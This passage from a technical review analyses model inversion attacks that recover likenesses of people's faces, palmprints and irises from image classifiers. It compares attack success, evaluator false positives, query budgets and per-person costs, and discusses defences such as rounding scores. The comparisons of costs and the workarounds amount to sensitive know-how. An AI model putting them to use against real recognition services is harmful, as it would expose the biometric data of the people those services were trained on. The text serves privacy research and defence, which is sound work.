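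Han and colleagues also used the evaluator's internal features to measure the distance from each recovered image to the nearest real photograph of the target. On PubFig83, this distance was about 2,110 units for both the decoder's images and those of RLB-MI, the researchers' own score-based search. But the evaluator classified none of the decoder's images as the target, compared with 42% of RLB-MI's. A small distance is weak evidence of a likeness, because a blurred average face can be fairly close to everyone's photographs without looking like any one person.

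Coarse attributes such as gender are easier for a generator to draw than a likeness, but an attack recovers them only if they raise the target's score or keep the image classified as the target. An and colleagues recovered faces of the wrong gender, which shows that a classifier can be confident even when a coarse attribute is wrong. Most evaluations measure only whether the recovered face is identified as the right person, so they don't show how often hair, age or glasses are also correct.

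An attack that searches for a person doesn't try to match a particular photograph. If Dina smiles in nearly all her photographs, the classifier may associate the smile with her, and the recovered face may smile as well. That would reveal that she usually smiles in her photographs, but not what any one of them looks like. An attacker can set RLB-MI to produce more varied faces of one person, but much of that variety comes from its random starting codes, so a particular pose or background isn't evidence about the target.

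Decoders can recover some of these details because they start from the scores for one photograph, but a classifier discards many details when it computes those scores. Liu and Zhu reconstructed FaceScrub photographs from the outputs of two internal layers of a ResNet-50, which an attacker with score access can't see. Reconstructions from the earlier layer had an average structural similarity of 0.957, where 1 means identical, and those from the later layer averaged 0.622. Palmprint reconstructions from the late layers kept mostly the outline of the hand, and those from the classifier's predictions also lacked clear palm lines.

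### Faces, palmprints and irises

Liu and Zhu attacked three ResNet-50 classifiers, one each for faces, palmprints and irises, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of different kinds of image. They mainly studied how storing a classifier at lower numerical precision affects inversion, but they also attacked the unmodified classifiers. They used RLB-MI, which they call RL-MIA, and the label-only BREP-MI. They kept one final image per person and counted failures. Strict success requires both the target classifier and a ResNet-101 evaluator to classify the image as the intended person.

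| | Faces | Palmprints | Irises |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacked | 530 | 50 | 150 |
| Public images | 195,721 | 4,682 | 17,000 |
| Target classifier's accuracy (%) | 78.98 | 99.01 | 95.20 |
| Evaluator's accuracy (%) | 96.37 | 96.06 | 95.20 |
| RL-MIA, strict success (%) | 57.92 | 54.00 | 90.67 |
| BREP-MI, strict success (%) | 52.08 | 20.00 | 66.00 |

RL-MIA recovered 136 of the 150 irises and 27 of the 50 palmprints, while BREP-MI recovered 99 irises and 10 palmprints. These results suggest that attacks can recover fine texture, even with label-only access. However, strict success shows only that two networks classified the image as the right person. If the iris photographs include eyelids, lashes or reflections from glasses, both networks may rely partly on those.

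Two other label-only attacks also did poorly on palmprints. LOKT, which trains a substitute model on generated images, succeeded about as often on palmprints as on faces, so BREP-MI's gap between the two doesn't occur with every attack. On four low-precision versions of the palmprint classifier, LOKT's strict success was between 4% and 10%. The diffusion attack, which generates an image directly from a name, also recovered few palmprints when Liu and Zhu tested it.

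Their explanation has three parts. First, images of the same palm varied least relative to the overall spread, at 0.641, compared with 0.796 for irises and 0.875 for faces, and a tighter cluster gives the attacker a smaller region to hit. Second, in the most finely textured patches of an image, fine detail made up about 9% of the signal for faces, 32% for palmprints and 41% for irises. Third, the generator may not have learned to draw enough different patterns of palm lines.

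Both attacks succeeded most often on irises, although irises have even more local texture than palmprints and were almost as tightly clustered in the classifier's deepest measured layer (0.246 against 0.220). Neither variation nor texture alone can therefore explain the results. The generator is the most plausible of the three explanations, especially since the iris generator was trained on 17,000 images of 850 people and the palmprint generator on 4,682 images of 260. Training the iris generator on an equally small set would test this.

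Liu and Zhu acknowledge other confounds in the comparison. The three classifiers distinguish different numbers of people and differ in accuracy. The face classifier misclassifies more than a fifth of real test photographs, which may have made its outputs less useful to the attacks. The results therefore don't show that irises are inherently easier to recover than faces.

Differences in accuracy also make it harder to compare types of network. When Liu and Zhu replaced the iris ResNet-50 with a Swin transformer, which processes an image as a set of interacting patches, strict success fell to 20% for RL-MIA and 6.67% for BREP-MI. But the Swin classifier was only 68.93% accurate, against 95.20% for the ResNet-50, and attacks generally work better on more accurate classifiers. The evaluator was also a ResNet, so its classifications may match a ResNet target's more often than a transformer's.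 When Liu and Zhu judged the same images with a Swin evaluator, the success rates and some of the trends changed.

### What the public photographs contribute

One way to measure the generator's contribution is to change the public photographs it is trained on while keeping the same kind of target classifier. Kahla and colleagues trained BREP-MI's generator first on other people from the targets' dataset, then on FFHQ. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with BREP-MI and RLB-MI. Each cell gives attack accuracy in percent with the original public photographs, then with FFHQ.

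| Private photographs | Other people in the same dataset | BREP-MI, in Kahla and colleagues | BREP-MI, in Han and colleagues | RLB-MI, in Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 9,177 | 75.67 → 46.00 | 72.1 → 41.0 | 79.3 → 43.3 |
| FaceScrub | 330 | 35.68 → 39.20 | 32.5 → 26.0 | 47.5 → 38.5 |
| PubFig83 | 33 | 66.00 → 80.00 | 40.0 → 36.0 | 42.0 → 40.0 |

In Kahla and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, BREP-MI recovered 227 people before the change to FFHQ and 89 fewer after it. The private photographs were the same, so the difference comes from which faces the generator could produce. If no latent code produces both Anna's jaw and her eyes, the search can at best find the closest face available.

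Kahla and colleagues attribute the opposite result on PubFig83 to the small number of people in its public set. A generator trained on only 33 people learns little about how faces vary, so switching to the more varied FFHQ helps despite its different style. CelebA already supplies thousands of people, so the switch mainly adds a mismatch in style. In their experiments, the gradient-based attack KED-MI followed the same pattern with FFHQ, rising from 62% to 88% on PubFig83 and falling from 82% to 48% on CelebA.

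Han and colleagues found a decline on all three datasets and suggest that differences in cropping, age, gender, lighting and background caused it. They trained on only 30,000 of FFHQ's 70,000 photographs, which still provide far more variety than 33 people do. Their BREP-MI also started much lower on PubFig83, at 20 of the 50 targets instead of 33. When Nguyen and colleagues ran BREP-MI for comparison with LOKT, its accuracy rose on PubFig83 and fell slightly on FaceScrub. All three groups found the drop on CelebA, so it is well supported, while the gain on PubFig83 is likely but depends on the set-up.

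An experiment by Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, shows how much of a recovered picture need not come from the private data. They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each FaceScrub training photograph, trained a ResNet-152 on what remained, and attacked it with PPA, which uses the classifier's weights to search through a face generator. The table compares the result with those for two classifiers trained on whole photographs, one of which was stopped early so that its accuracy would be similar to that of the classifier trained on damaged ones.

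| Training | Accuracy on test photographs (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 95.8 | 88.1 |
| Whole photographs, stopped early | 91.7 | 63.4 |
| 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0 | 59.2 |

The attack worked almost as well on the classifier trained without most of the pixels as on the one with similar accuracy. The generator must have supplied much of the skin, hair and background, since the training photographs no longer contained them in full.

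The attack may have recovered only information that was still in the training data. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a small sample can preserve most of a face. In a 224 × 224 photograph, 2.2% of the pixels is about 1,100, as many as in a 33 × 33 thumbnail, and people can often recognise a face at that size. The remaining pixels could hold enough identity cues for the classifier, and the generator could turn those cues into a detailed portrait.

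### When the target and the evaluator disagree

A generator makes any face look realistic, so attack accuracy relies on an evaluator to judge whether it is the right face. Liu and Zhu's palmprint results show how much the measured accuracy depends on the choice of evaluator. The table covers one low-precision version of their palmprint classifier, which still recognised 96% of real test images. For the last two columns, Liu and Zhu used the networks' internal features to find the real palmprint most similar to each recovered image, then checked whether it belonged to the intended person. All figures in the table are percentages of the 50 targets.

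| Attack | Target accepts | Evaluator accepts | Both accept | Nearest match correct, target's features | Nearest match correct, evaluator's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI | 94 | 20 | 20 | 68 | 20 |
| RL-MIA | 64 | 28 | 28 | 64 | 24 |
| LOKT | 30 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 4 |

The target model assigned the target label to 47 of BREP-MI's palmprints, but the evaluator assigned it to only 10. BREP-MI keeps only images that the target model gives this label, so the label is almost no evidence that an image resembles the real palmprint. The target model assigned the target label to RL-MIA's images less often, but the evaluator gave the same label to 14 of the 32 images that received it.

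A generator that draws palm lines poorly could produce a large region of similar but wrong palmprints, all with the target label. BREP-MI would move to the middle of that region and stop, since it could not detect the mistake from the labels. This would explain why the label-only attack scored so well on the target model and so badly on the evaluator.

The evaluator recognised 96% of real palmprints, but it was trained on only 566 images, about 11 per person, so it might also reject a good likeness that differs from them in style. Strict success doesn't correct that error, because it only removes images that one network accepts and the other rejects. It also still counts an image as a success when both networks wrongly accept it.

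### False positives that both classifiers accept

The evaluator and the target classifier are likely to make the same mistakes, because researchers usually train both on the same private photographs and to choose among the same names. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) measured this problem by using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text, as the judge instead. For each recovered image, they showed Gemini four real photographs of the target person and asked whether the image showed the same person. They did this for 27 combinations of attack or defence, target classifier and dataset, and separately for BREP-MI.

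A false positive is an image that the evaluator accepts and Gemini rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of Gemini's rejections that the evaluator accepts. The success rate measured by the evaluators was above 90% in several of the 27 cases, but the rate measured by Gemini never reached 80%. The table shows BREP-MI and four other cases. The other attacks all use the target's weights. All figures are percentages.

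| Attack (private photographs) | Public images | Evaluator accepts | Gemini accepts | Evaluator accepts, if Gemini accepts | Evaluator accepts, if Gemini rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI (CelebA) | Not stated | 80.94 | 72.91 | 81.65 | 79.01 |
| PLG-MI (CelebA) | CelebA | 98.73 | 73.73 | 98.46 | 99.49 |
| PLG-MI (CelebA) | FFHQ | 88.67 | 48.47 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| PPA (FaceScrub) | FFHQ | 91.39 | 28.37 | 94.58 | 90.09 |
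| IF-GMI (FaceScrub) | Faces in artworks | 72.50 | 1.56 | 90.91 | 72.21 |

For BREP-MI, the evaluator and Gemini both accepted about 60% of the images. The evaluator alone accepted another 21%, and Gemini alone accepted 13%. These disagreements largely cancel in the totals, so the two overall success rates differ by only eight points. The evaluator accepted 82% of the images that Gemini accepted and 79% of those that Gemini rejected, so its verdict on an image is almost useless for predicting Gemini's.

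The choice of public images matters more when Gemini judges the results. Switching PLG-MI's public images from CelebA to FFHQ lowered its success by 10 points according to the evaluator and by 25 according to Gemini. With artworks as the public images, Gemini accepted hardly any faces. Some of the rejected faces may have had the right features but looked like paintings, and Gemini's instructions mentioned ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses but not artistic style.

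Gemini's reliability therefore matters. On real FaceScrub photographs, it accepted 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones. Its answers on recovered images changed little with different reference photographs, and somewhat more with different wordings of the question. Ho and colleagues also had four people judge each of 300 recovered images, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people considered a match. It also accepted 23% of the images that people rejected according to one table, and 15% according to another.

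Against the same human judgements, the evaluator's false-positive rate was 43.7%. That is serious, but well below most of the rates measured against Gemini, which ranged from 41% to 99% for classifiers without a defence. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the human test covered fewer cases and left out the images on which people disagreed. The human test also included only attacks that use the target's weights, so the evidence that evaluators overstate success is strongest for those attacks. For BREP-MI, the only evidence is the comparison with Gemini, and Ho and colleagues did not test a score-based search.

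To explain the false positives, Ho and colleagues compare them with Type I adversarial examples. These are the reverse of the usual kind: the image changes so much that people see something different, but the classifier keeps its answer. A recovered face that looks nothing like Anna but is still classified as her fits this definition. Because the match is true by definition, the comparison doesn't show why the evaluator makes the same mistake.

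One test compared recovered images that the judge had rejected with photographs of strangers from FFHQ, each assigned a random FaceScrub name. An Inception-v3 evaluator gave the intended name to 89.04% of the rejected images and the assigned name to 0.94% of the strangers. For a second evaluator, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%. In a similar test with CelebA, they were 97.55% and 0%.

The rejected images contain something that both classifiers associate with the target. However, strangers with random names are a weak control, because the attack selected images to which the target classifier gave the right name. A better control would use photographs of strangers whom the target classifier had mistaken for that person. Without it, the test can't distinguish a pattern that means nothing to people from a real but partial likeness, such as the right eyes in the wrong face.

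### Features that people cannot see

A classifier can use patterns in a photograph that people don't notice. Research on adversarial examples divides the features a classifier learns into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature, such as the shape of a nose, still points to the same person after a tiny change to the pixels. A non-robust feature is a faint pattern that helps identify people in new photographs, but a tiny change can make it point to someone else.

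Torp and colleagues argue that inversion works to the extent that a classifier relies on robust features. A search through a face generator can adjust features such as the nose or hairline, and if the classifier responds to these, its outputs can guide the search towards a likeness of the target. When the classifier responds mainly to faint patterns, following its outputs need not make the face look more like the target.

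Researchers first tested the more common view that inversion succeeds because classifiers memorise their training data. They shuffled the names in the FaceScrub training set, so that a ResNet-152 could fit them only by memorising each photograph. It learned 99.6% of the shuffled names but recognised almost nobody in new photographs. Shuffling increased the distance between the recovered faces and the nearest training photograph with the same name from 0.768 to 1.249, as measured by a separate face-recognition network.

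The attack failed against a classifier that had memorised nearly all its training data. But shuffling the names had assigned each one to photographs of many different people, so no name had a single face for the attack to recover. The result shows that memorisation isn't enough for this kind of attack to succeed, though it doesn't rule out other ways of extracting the memorised photographs.

Torp and colleagues studied 18 face classifiers, some trained normally and some with one of three defences against inversion. They measured how often each classifier stayed correct when an adversarial attack changed the pixels very slightly. These measurements and ordinary test accuracy together accounted for about 93% of the variation in PPA's attack accuracy, though test accuracy added almost nothing. Because the fit used four predictors and only 18 classifiers, it may be worse on new classifiers. The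 relationship also didn't hold for defences that work mainly by disrupting the attacker's gradients.

Torp and colleagues provided stronger evidence by intervening in training. They took a photograph of one person, say Anna, added a faint pattern that made the classifier answer "Beth", and trained the classifier to treat "Beth" as the correct answer. They also trained it on ordinary photographs with their true names. This encouraged it to rely on the faint pattern and ignore the visible face. They trained five ResNet-152 classifiers this way and five on ordinary photographs alone. PPA's attack accuracy was 6.5% on the first group and 84% on the second.

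These tests used attacks with full access to the classifier's weights. Score-based and label-only searches would probably also recover less from the altered classifiers, because they too depend on the classifier responding to features that a generator can produce. A decoder might behave differently, since it learns from any differences that remain in the scores, whether or not they come from visible features.

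The 84% and 6.5% figures are also harder to interpret because they come from an Inception-v3 evaluator. Ho and colleagues examined a defence from the correlation that starts with a network trained on public data and retrains only its later layers on the private photographs. On a ResNet-101, it reduced PPA's success rate from 84.69% to 34.17% when measured with the evaluator, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% when measured with Gemini. The defence seems to have removed many images that fooled both classifiers without greatly reducing the number that looked like the target.

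The same cause could explain some of the effect that Torp and colleagues found. A classifier that relies on unusual patterns shares fewer of them with the evaluator, so fewer poor likenesses would pass as successes. This probably does not explain the whole effect, because they also measured distances with the separate face-recognition network. For the same kind of defence on a ResNet-152, the distance from the real photographs rose from 0.781 to 1.072, which suggests that the recovered faces did become less like the targets. Their own training method also did better than the other defences on this measure. Having people judge the recovered faces would show how much of the fall from 84% to 6.5% is a real loss of likeness.

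## Query requirements and what scores add to labels

Scores give an attacker more information than the label, because the label is the class with the highest score and the scores can't be worked out from it. Score access should therefore be worth at least as much as label-only access. But in a 2022 comparison by Kahla and colleagues, their label-only attack recovered 75.67% of its CelebA targets, while a score-based decoder recovered 1.67%.

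### Why scores can't hurt the best attack

An attacker with score access can run any label-only attack, such as BREP-MI, by reading only the top class from each score vector, and the attack will return the same face. The best score-based attack is therefore at least as good as the best label-only one, given the same classifier, public photographs and number of queries. Kahla and colleagues write that score access should in theory set an upper bound on their own attack's performance.

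For input reconstruction, Liu and Zhu give a limit that applies to every attack:

R_X(D) ≤ I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; O).

As before, X is the original image, X̂ is the reconstruction, and O is everything the attacker has observed or already knows, including every query and answer. The rate-distortion function R_X(D) is the least information about X that a reconstruction needs for its average error to be at most D. A smaller error requires more information. The attack produces X̂ from O alone, so X̂ can't contain more information about X than O does.

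Suppose 100 independent numbers describe a photograph, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Guessing zero for all of them gives a mean squared error of 1, and reducing the error to D takes at least 50 log₂(1/D) bits. One label from a classifier that distinguishes 1,000 people carries at most 10 bits, so an attack using only that label could not get the error below 0.87. If the score vector carried 200 bits, the lower limit would be 0.06.

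Labels from a real classifier limit what can be learned about the image just as much. Liu and Zhu estimated that, in their 50-class palmprint classifier, a single class drawn at random according to the scores reveals about 5.4 bits about the image, out of a possible 5.6. They did not measure how much the full score vector reveals.

The bound limits the best possible attack, but an attack with a poor decoder can do much worse, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular score-based attack will beat a particular label-only one. Liu and Zhu also restrict the bound to input reconstruction, because a recovered face can be typical of Anna without being close to any one photograph of her.

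In class recovery, the attacker can collect many labels, so the small amount of information in each one matters less. BREP-MI uses each label as a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, so 16,000 queries provide up to 16,000 bits. A latent code of 100 numbers, each stored to ten binary digits, takes only 1,000 bits. But labels don't reveal how the scores vary within a class. Two classifiers could have the same boundaries and still give their highest score for Anna to different faces. An attacker could tell these classifiers apart with a few scores, but not with any number of labels.

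### How a label-only attack came out ahead

Kahla and colleagues compared BREP-MI with LB-MI, the score-based decoder, and with GMI and KED-MI, two attacks that use the classifier's weights to search through a generator. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 and added two score-based searches, MIRROR and their own RLB-MI. The table gives attack accuracy in percent against three classifiers trained on CelebA. Han and colleagues call FaceNet64 Face.evoLVe.

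| Attack | Access | FaceNet64, 2022 | FaceNet64, 2023 | ResNet-152, 2022 | ResNet-152, 2023 | VGG16, 2022 | VGG16, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Weights | 32.0 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| KED-MI | Weights | 82.0 | 74.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| LB-MI | Scores | 1.7 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| MIRROR | Scores | – | 53.0 | – | 57.0 | – | 41.3 |
| RLB-MI | Scores | – | 79.3 | – | 80.4 | – | 65.9 |
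| BREP-MI | Labels | 75.7 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 58.1 |

LB-MI did badly because it ran its decoder on a made-up score vector for each person and never queried the classifier with an image chosen to resemble the target. BREP-MI makes thousands of queries about each person and uses the earlier answers to choose each new image. It also uses a generator to search for images, which LB-MI doesn't have.

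GMI did worse than BREP-MI despite having the weights and the same generator. Kahla and colleagues suggest that GMI fails because it maximises the score of a single image, which can lead it to an isolated peak that doesn't represent the person. BREP-MI and KED-MI search for a whole neighbourhood of images that the classifier assigns to the target. An attacker with the weights could have run BREP-MI and recovered 75.7% of the targets, so GMI's 32% is due to its weak method and doesn't measure how useful the weights are.

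RLB-MI, which uses scores adaptively, beat BREP-MI by 7 to 8 points on each classifier. It also led by 2 to 15 points in the same researchers' tests on other private and public datasets. MIRROR also uses scores but trailed BREP-MI by 16 to 19 points.

The same year, LOKT, the label-only attack of Nguyen and colleagues, overtook RLB-MI, reaching between 87% and 94% on the same three types of network. Han and colleagues trained their own classifiers, so a difference of a few points between the papers would mean little, but LOKT's lead is 12 to 21 points. An attacker with score access could also run LOKT, or train LOKT's substitute model on the scores, so this lead doesn't make labels better than scores.

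### The same training with and without scores

A fairer test would keep the method fixed and change only the classifier's answers. Li and colleagues came close when they trained substitutes for two classifiers of 8,631 people on the same real photographs from the private dataset, once with the target's scores and once with only the correct names. They also trained substitutes on generated faces with scores, as in their attack, SMILE. The table gives the percentage of real photographs that each Inception substitute recognised.

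| Target classifier | Training images | Real photographs, names only | Real photographs, scores | CelebA generator, scores | FFHQ generator, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 2,500 | 10.83 | 11.74 | 21.84 | 36.54 |
| Inception | 5,000 | 18.61 | 21.49 | 20.63 | 40.17 |
| Inception | 10,000 | 25.84 | 39.64 | 24.87 | 45.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,500 | 8.19 | 8.23 | 8.91 | 20.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 17.85 | 18.90 | 9.16 | 23.78 |
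| ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 27.98 | 33.24 | 14.27 | 32.29 |

With real photographs, scores always helped, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to 14 points. The substitute learned more from 2,500 generated faces than from 2,500 real photographs of people the target was trained to recognize. Li and colleagues attribute this to the target's confidence. The target gave its private photographs high top scores, so the other scores added little information to the label. It spread its scores for generated faces over more people, so each output contained information about several of them.

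This is the best direct evidence of what scores add, but it measures the substitute's accuracy, not how closely the recovered faces resemble the real ones. It also uses the correct names in place of the target's labels, though the two differ little because both targets recognise well over 90% of real photographs.

Scores also make each query in a direct search more useful. If the latent code has 100 numbers and the scores are exact, the attacker can learn the slope in every direction from 101 queries, one for the starting image and one after slightly changing each number in turn. With 101 labels for points sampled on a sphere, as in BREP-MI, the estimated direction would be about 60 degrees off, even in the favourable case of a flat boundary with half the points on the wrong side.

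### What BREP-MI spends on one person

Published query totals are hard to compare because they cover different stages of an attack. An attacker may query the target to train a generator or substitute model, find a starting image, run the search, and choose the final image. BREP-MI, RLB-MI and MIRROR train their generators on public photographs without querying the target.

BREP-MI queries the labels of 32 points in each round of its search. It needs an average of 336 rounds to reach a radius of 7.43 and 503 to reach 9.65, or about 10,800 and 16,100 queries. These totals roughly match the 10,000 to 16,000 queries that Kahla and colleagues report for recovering one person.

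The complete attack needs many more queries. It uses one extra query to check each proposed move, and up to 32,000 on the last radius before it gives up. About 71% of the targets reach radius 12.55 and only 20% reach the next one, so a typical search succeeds at 12.55 after 747 rounds and then fails at the next radius for another 1,000. At 33 queries per round, that is about 57,700 queries.

Nguyen and colleagues counted 17.98 million queries for BREP-MI against the same type of classifier. They targeted 300 people, so the attack averaged about 59,900 queries per person, including the search for a starting image. This is four to six times the figure in the original BREP-MI paper. The queries spent at the final, failed radius probably explain most of the difference.

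Most of those extra queries add few successes. At radius 7.43, after an average of 10,800 queries per person, the evaluator already recognised 215 of the 300 people. The complete attack raised this to 227. Stopping every attack at 7.43 would save roughly four-fifths of the queries, though the saving would vary by person, since the slowest target took 1,721 rounds to reach that radius.

Kahla and colleagues also tested whether to use a fixed query budget for more rounds or for more points per round. With small budgets, more rounds worked slightly better. With large budgets, labeling more points per round worked better and made each direction more accurate.

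### The cost of finding a start

BREP-MI also uses queries to find its starting face. If a fraction p of random faces get the target's label, the search takes 1/p queries on average. If only one face in 100,000 gets it, the search takes an average of 100,000 queries, more than the rest of the attack.

An attack could also need far more queries than the average. After 100,000 queries, an attacker would still have a 37% chance of having found no starting point, and would need about 460,000 to be 99% sure of finding one. Han and colleagues criticise BREP-MI because an attacker can't know in advance how many queries the first step will need, or whether it will ever succeed.

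An attacker with many targets can use the same queries for all of them, because every labelled face is a possible start for the person the model labels it as. Against the ResNet-50 of Li and colleagues, the first 2,500 faces from the CelebA generator provided starts for about 1,020 people, or one for every 2.4 queries. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 faces added about 780 people, at nearly 13 queries each. Finding a start therefore takes few queries if the attacker will accept any victim, but can take very many if the attacker wants a particular person.

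### What score-based searches spend

RLB-MI doesn't need to start from an image that the classifier assigns to the target person, because its reward can rank faces assigned to someone else. Han and colleagues trained it for 40,000 one-step episodes per person. In their main setting, the two images in the reward are identical, so one query per episode is enough. Li and colleagues count 80,000 queries for RLB-MI, which would be right if the software submits both copies. The final image is the one with the highest score, and an attacker who saves the scores from training can choose it without further queries.

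Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, so an attacker could stop before 40,000 episodes, as with BREP-MI. Stopping early might lose more accuracy on classifiers that cover many people, where accuracy levelled off later.

Li and colleagues count 100,000 queries for MIRROR's initial sample of faces and another 20,000 for each person. Because every person shares the same initial sample, MIRROR needs more queries than RLB-MI for one person but far fewer for 50.

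Shou lists 20,000 queries for PPO-MI and 40,000 for RLB-MI, but this saving is doubtful because Shou also reports 40,000 episodes for PPO-MI. Each step of the algorithm, as printed in the paper, queries two images that normally differ, so 40,000 episodes would take at least 80,000 queries. That is twice the figure for RLB-MI when RLB-MI queries each image once.

### Spreading the cost of a substitute

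LOKT makes almost all its queries before it attacks any individual. Nguyen and colleagues report 12.16 million queries to train its generator and classifier on CelebA, and another 500,000 to label the faces used to train separate substitutes. The first figure roughly matches their settings of 20,000 training rounds with five batches of 128 faces each, which total 12.8 million faces. The later gradient search uses only the substitute and adds no queries.

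For N people, an attack with a shared cost F and a cost v per person takes

total queries = F + vN.

LOKT uses 12.66 million queries however many people it attacks, while BREP-MI uses about 59,900 per person and almost none beyond that. LOKT therefore needs fewer queries when attacking more than about 211 people (12.66 million / 59,900). It used 30% fewer for the 300 people that Nguyen and colleagues attacked. Attacking all 1,000 people with LOKT would take just over a fifth of the queries BREP-MI needs, but attacking a single person would take over 200 times as many.

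The number of queries shared across identities also depends on the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 training rounds for FaceScrub and 3,000 for PubFig83. With the same batch size, those rounds would take about 3.2 million and 1.9 million queries, or 16,000 for each of the 200 FaceScrub identities and 38,000 for each of the 50 in PubFig83.

The table applies the formula to each attack, on the assumption that the number of queries per person stays the same as the number of targets grows. The experiments used different classifiers, so the totals compare query budgets, not the number of queries each attack would need to be equally successful.

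| Attack and source of the count | Access | Shared queries | Queries per person | Total for 1 person | Total for 50 people | Total for 300 people | What the total omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI to radius 9.65, from the rounds in Kahla and colleagues | Labels | 0 | 16,100 | 16,100 | 805,000 | 4.8 million | Finding a start, checking moves, the failed last radius |
| BREP-MI, complete, Nguyen and colleagues | Labels | 0 | 59,900 | 59,900 | 3.0 million | 18.0 million | Extra cost for rare names in larger classifiers |
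| LOKT with separate substitutes, Nguyen and colleagues | Labels | 12.66 million | 0 | 12.66 million | 12.66 million | 12.66 million | Trial runs to choose settings |
| RLB-MI, Han and colleagues | Scores | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.0 million | 12.0 million | Submitting the same image twice |
| RLB-MI, Li and colleagues | Scores | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 4.0 million | 24.0 million | Trial runs to choose settings |
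| MIRROR, Li and colleagues | Scores | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 6.1 million | Trial runs to choose settings |
| PPO-MI, Shou | Scores | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 million | 6.0 million | Possibly three-quarters or more of the queries |
| SMILE, Li and colleagues | Scores | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 52,500 | 302,500 | Training the face-recognition network it starts from, which needs no queries to the target |

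Li and colleagues note that commercial face-recognition services charge $0.001 or more per call. At $0.001 per call, attacking one person would cost about $60 with BREP-MI, $40 to $80 with RLB-MI, $3.50 with SMILE and $12,660 with LOKT. Kahla and colleagues point out that services can also limit queries per minute or ban users who send too many. These measures may be a bigger obstacle than price. A provider could also notice a search because it submits thousands of similar faces in a row.

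SMILE's small query budget doesn't seem to reduce its accuracy much. Against a VGG16 that recognises 2,622 people, with a CelebA generator, SMILE recovered between 70% and 72% of its targets, depending on the substitute, compared with 71% for RLB-MI and 59% for MIRROR. Against SphereFace, a network that recognises 10,575 people, it recovered 39% to 52%, compared with none for RLB-MI and 16% for MIRROR.

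Using more queries can inflate an attack's measured success. Li and colleagues found that some of RLB-MI's successes were badly distorted faces that the evaluator classified as the target identity with high confidence. They attribute these to the large number of queries, which lets the search find images that fool both the target model and the evaluator.

SMILE needs so few queries partly because it uses scores and partly because it starts from a network that can already tell faces apart. Its label-only version also starts from such a network and uses between 2,500 and 20,000 queries in total, with no separate queries for each person, but it targets only the people who are easiest to reach.

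## What happens when the classifier's answers are changed

A provider can change what a classifier returns without changing what it has learned. It can round the scores, return fewer of them, return only the label, or make every answer look more or less confident. Each change is a possible defence and a test of which signal an attack depends on. For example, comparing the faces an attack reconstructs before and after the scores are rounded shows whether it needed the lost digits.

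### The same two faces under different rules

Suppose an attacker has generated two faces and wants to know which one the classifier of five employees scores as more like Anna. The invented scores for Anna, Beth, Carl, Dina and Eva, in that order, are (0.56, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06, 0.03) for face 1 and (0.64, 0.12, 0.13, 0.08, 0.03) for face 2. The table shows Anna's score and the highest rival score under several rules. A temperature above 1 makes the scores more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

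| What the service returns | Face 1 | Face 2 | Label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.56, rival 0.24 | 0.64, rival 0.13 | Anna |
| Scores rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 0.6, rival 0.2 | 0.6, rival 0.1 | Anna |
| The top score only | 0.56 | 0.64 | Anna |
| Softened scores (temperature 2) | 0.38, rival 0.25 | 0.41, rival 0.18 | Anna |
| Sharpened scores (temperature 0.1), three decimals | 1.000, rival 0.000 | 1.000, rival 0.000 | Anna |
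| The label only | – | – | Anna |

With exact scores, a search picks face 2. After rounding, the faces tie on Anna's score, but a search that also uses the margin still picks face 2. In the sharpened row, the faces tie on both score and margin.

A label-only attack receives "Anna" for both faces in every row. The rules alone imply that, with the same random numbers, BREP-MI would take the same steps and return the same image, and LOKT would train the same substitute.

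Liu and Zhu prove that the label can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the top two. For face 1 the gap is 0.32, so changes below 0.16 can't affect the label. Larger changes may also leave it the same. Sharpening, for example, adds 0.44 to Anna's score without changing the label.

An attacker can always ignore the scores, so a defence that leaves every label unchanged can't make the best attack weaker than the best label-only attack.

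### Rounding and shorter lists

Fredrikson and colleagues proposed rounding the scores in 2015, in the paper that introduced the pixel-by-pixel search. Rounding disrupts that search especially easily. If changing one pixel raises the target's score from 0.02500 to 0.02501, a service that rounds to three decimals returns 0.025 both times, so the attacker estimates a slope of zero. If the same happens at every pixel, the attacker can't tell from that step's queries which direction to move in.

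Searches through a generator compare whole faces, whose scores differ widely, so rounding should hurt them mainly at the start, when the target's score is very low. Rounding to two decimals turns every score below 0.005 into zero. RLB-MI would give the same reward to faces scoring 0.001 and 0.004, and MIRROR would have no basis for choosing the better parent from two such faces. Once a face scores a few hundredths, both attacks could work much as they do without rounding. Rounding should hurt decoders more, because much of the detail they use is in hundreds of very low scores.

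Returning only the top few scores has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues found that a decoder trained on shortened lists still produces recognisable faces but loses details such as pose. If the classifier returns only the five highest scores, a search gets no information about Anna until her score is among them. The attacker can get past this stage by generating random faces until one gets her label, as BREP-MI does.

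After that, a single score is enough to rank the faces. If Anna's score is p, nobody else's can exceed 1 − p, so the margin is at least 2p − 1. Truncation should therefore delay a search for someone whom random faces rarely resemble, but have little effect once the search has found a starting face. These are deductions from how the attacks work, not measured results.

### Returning only the label

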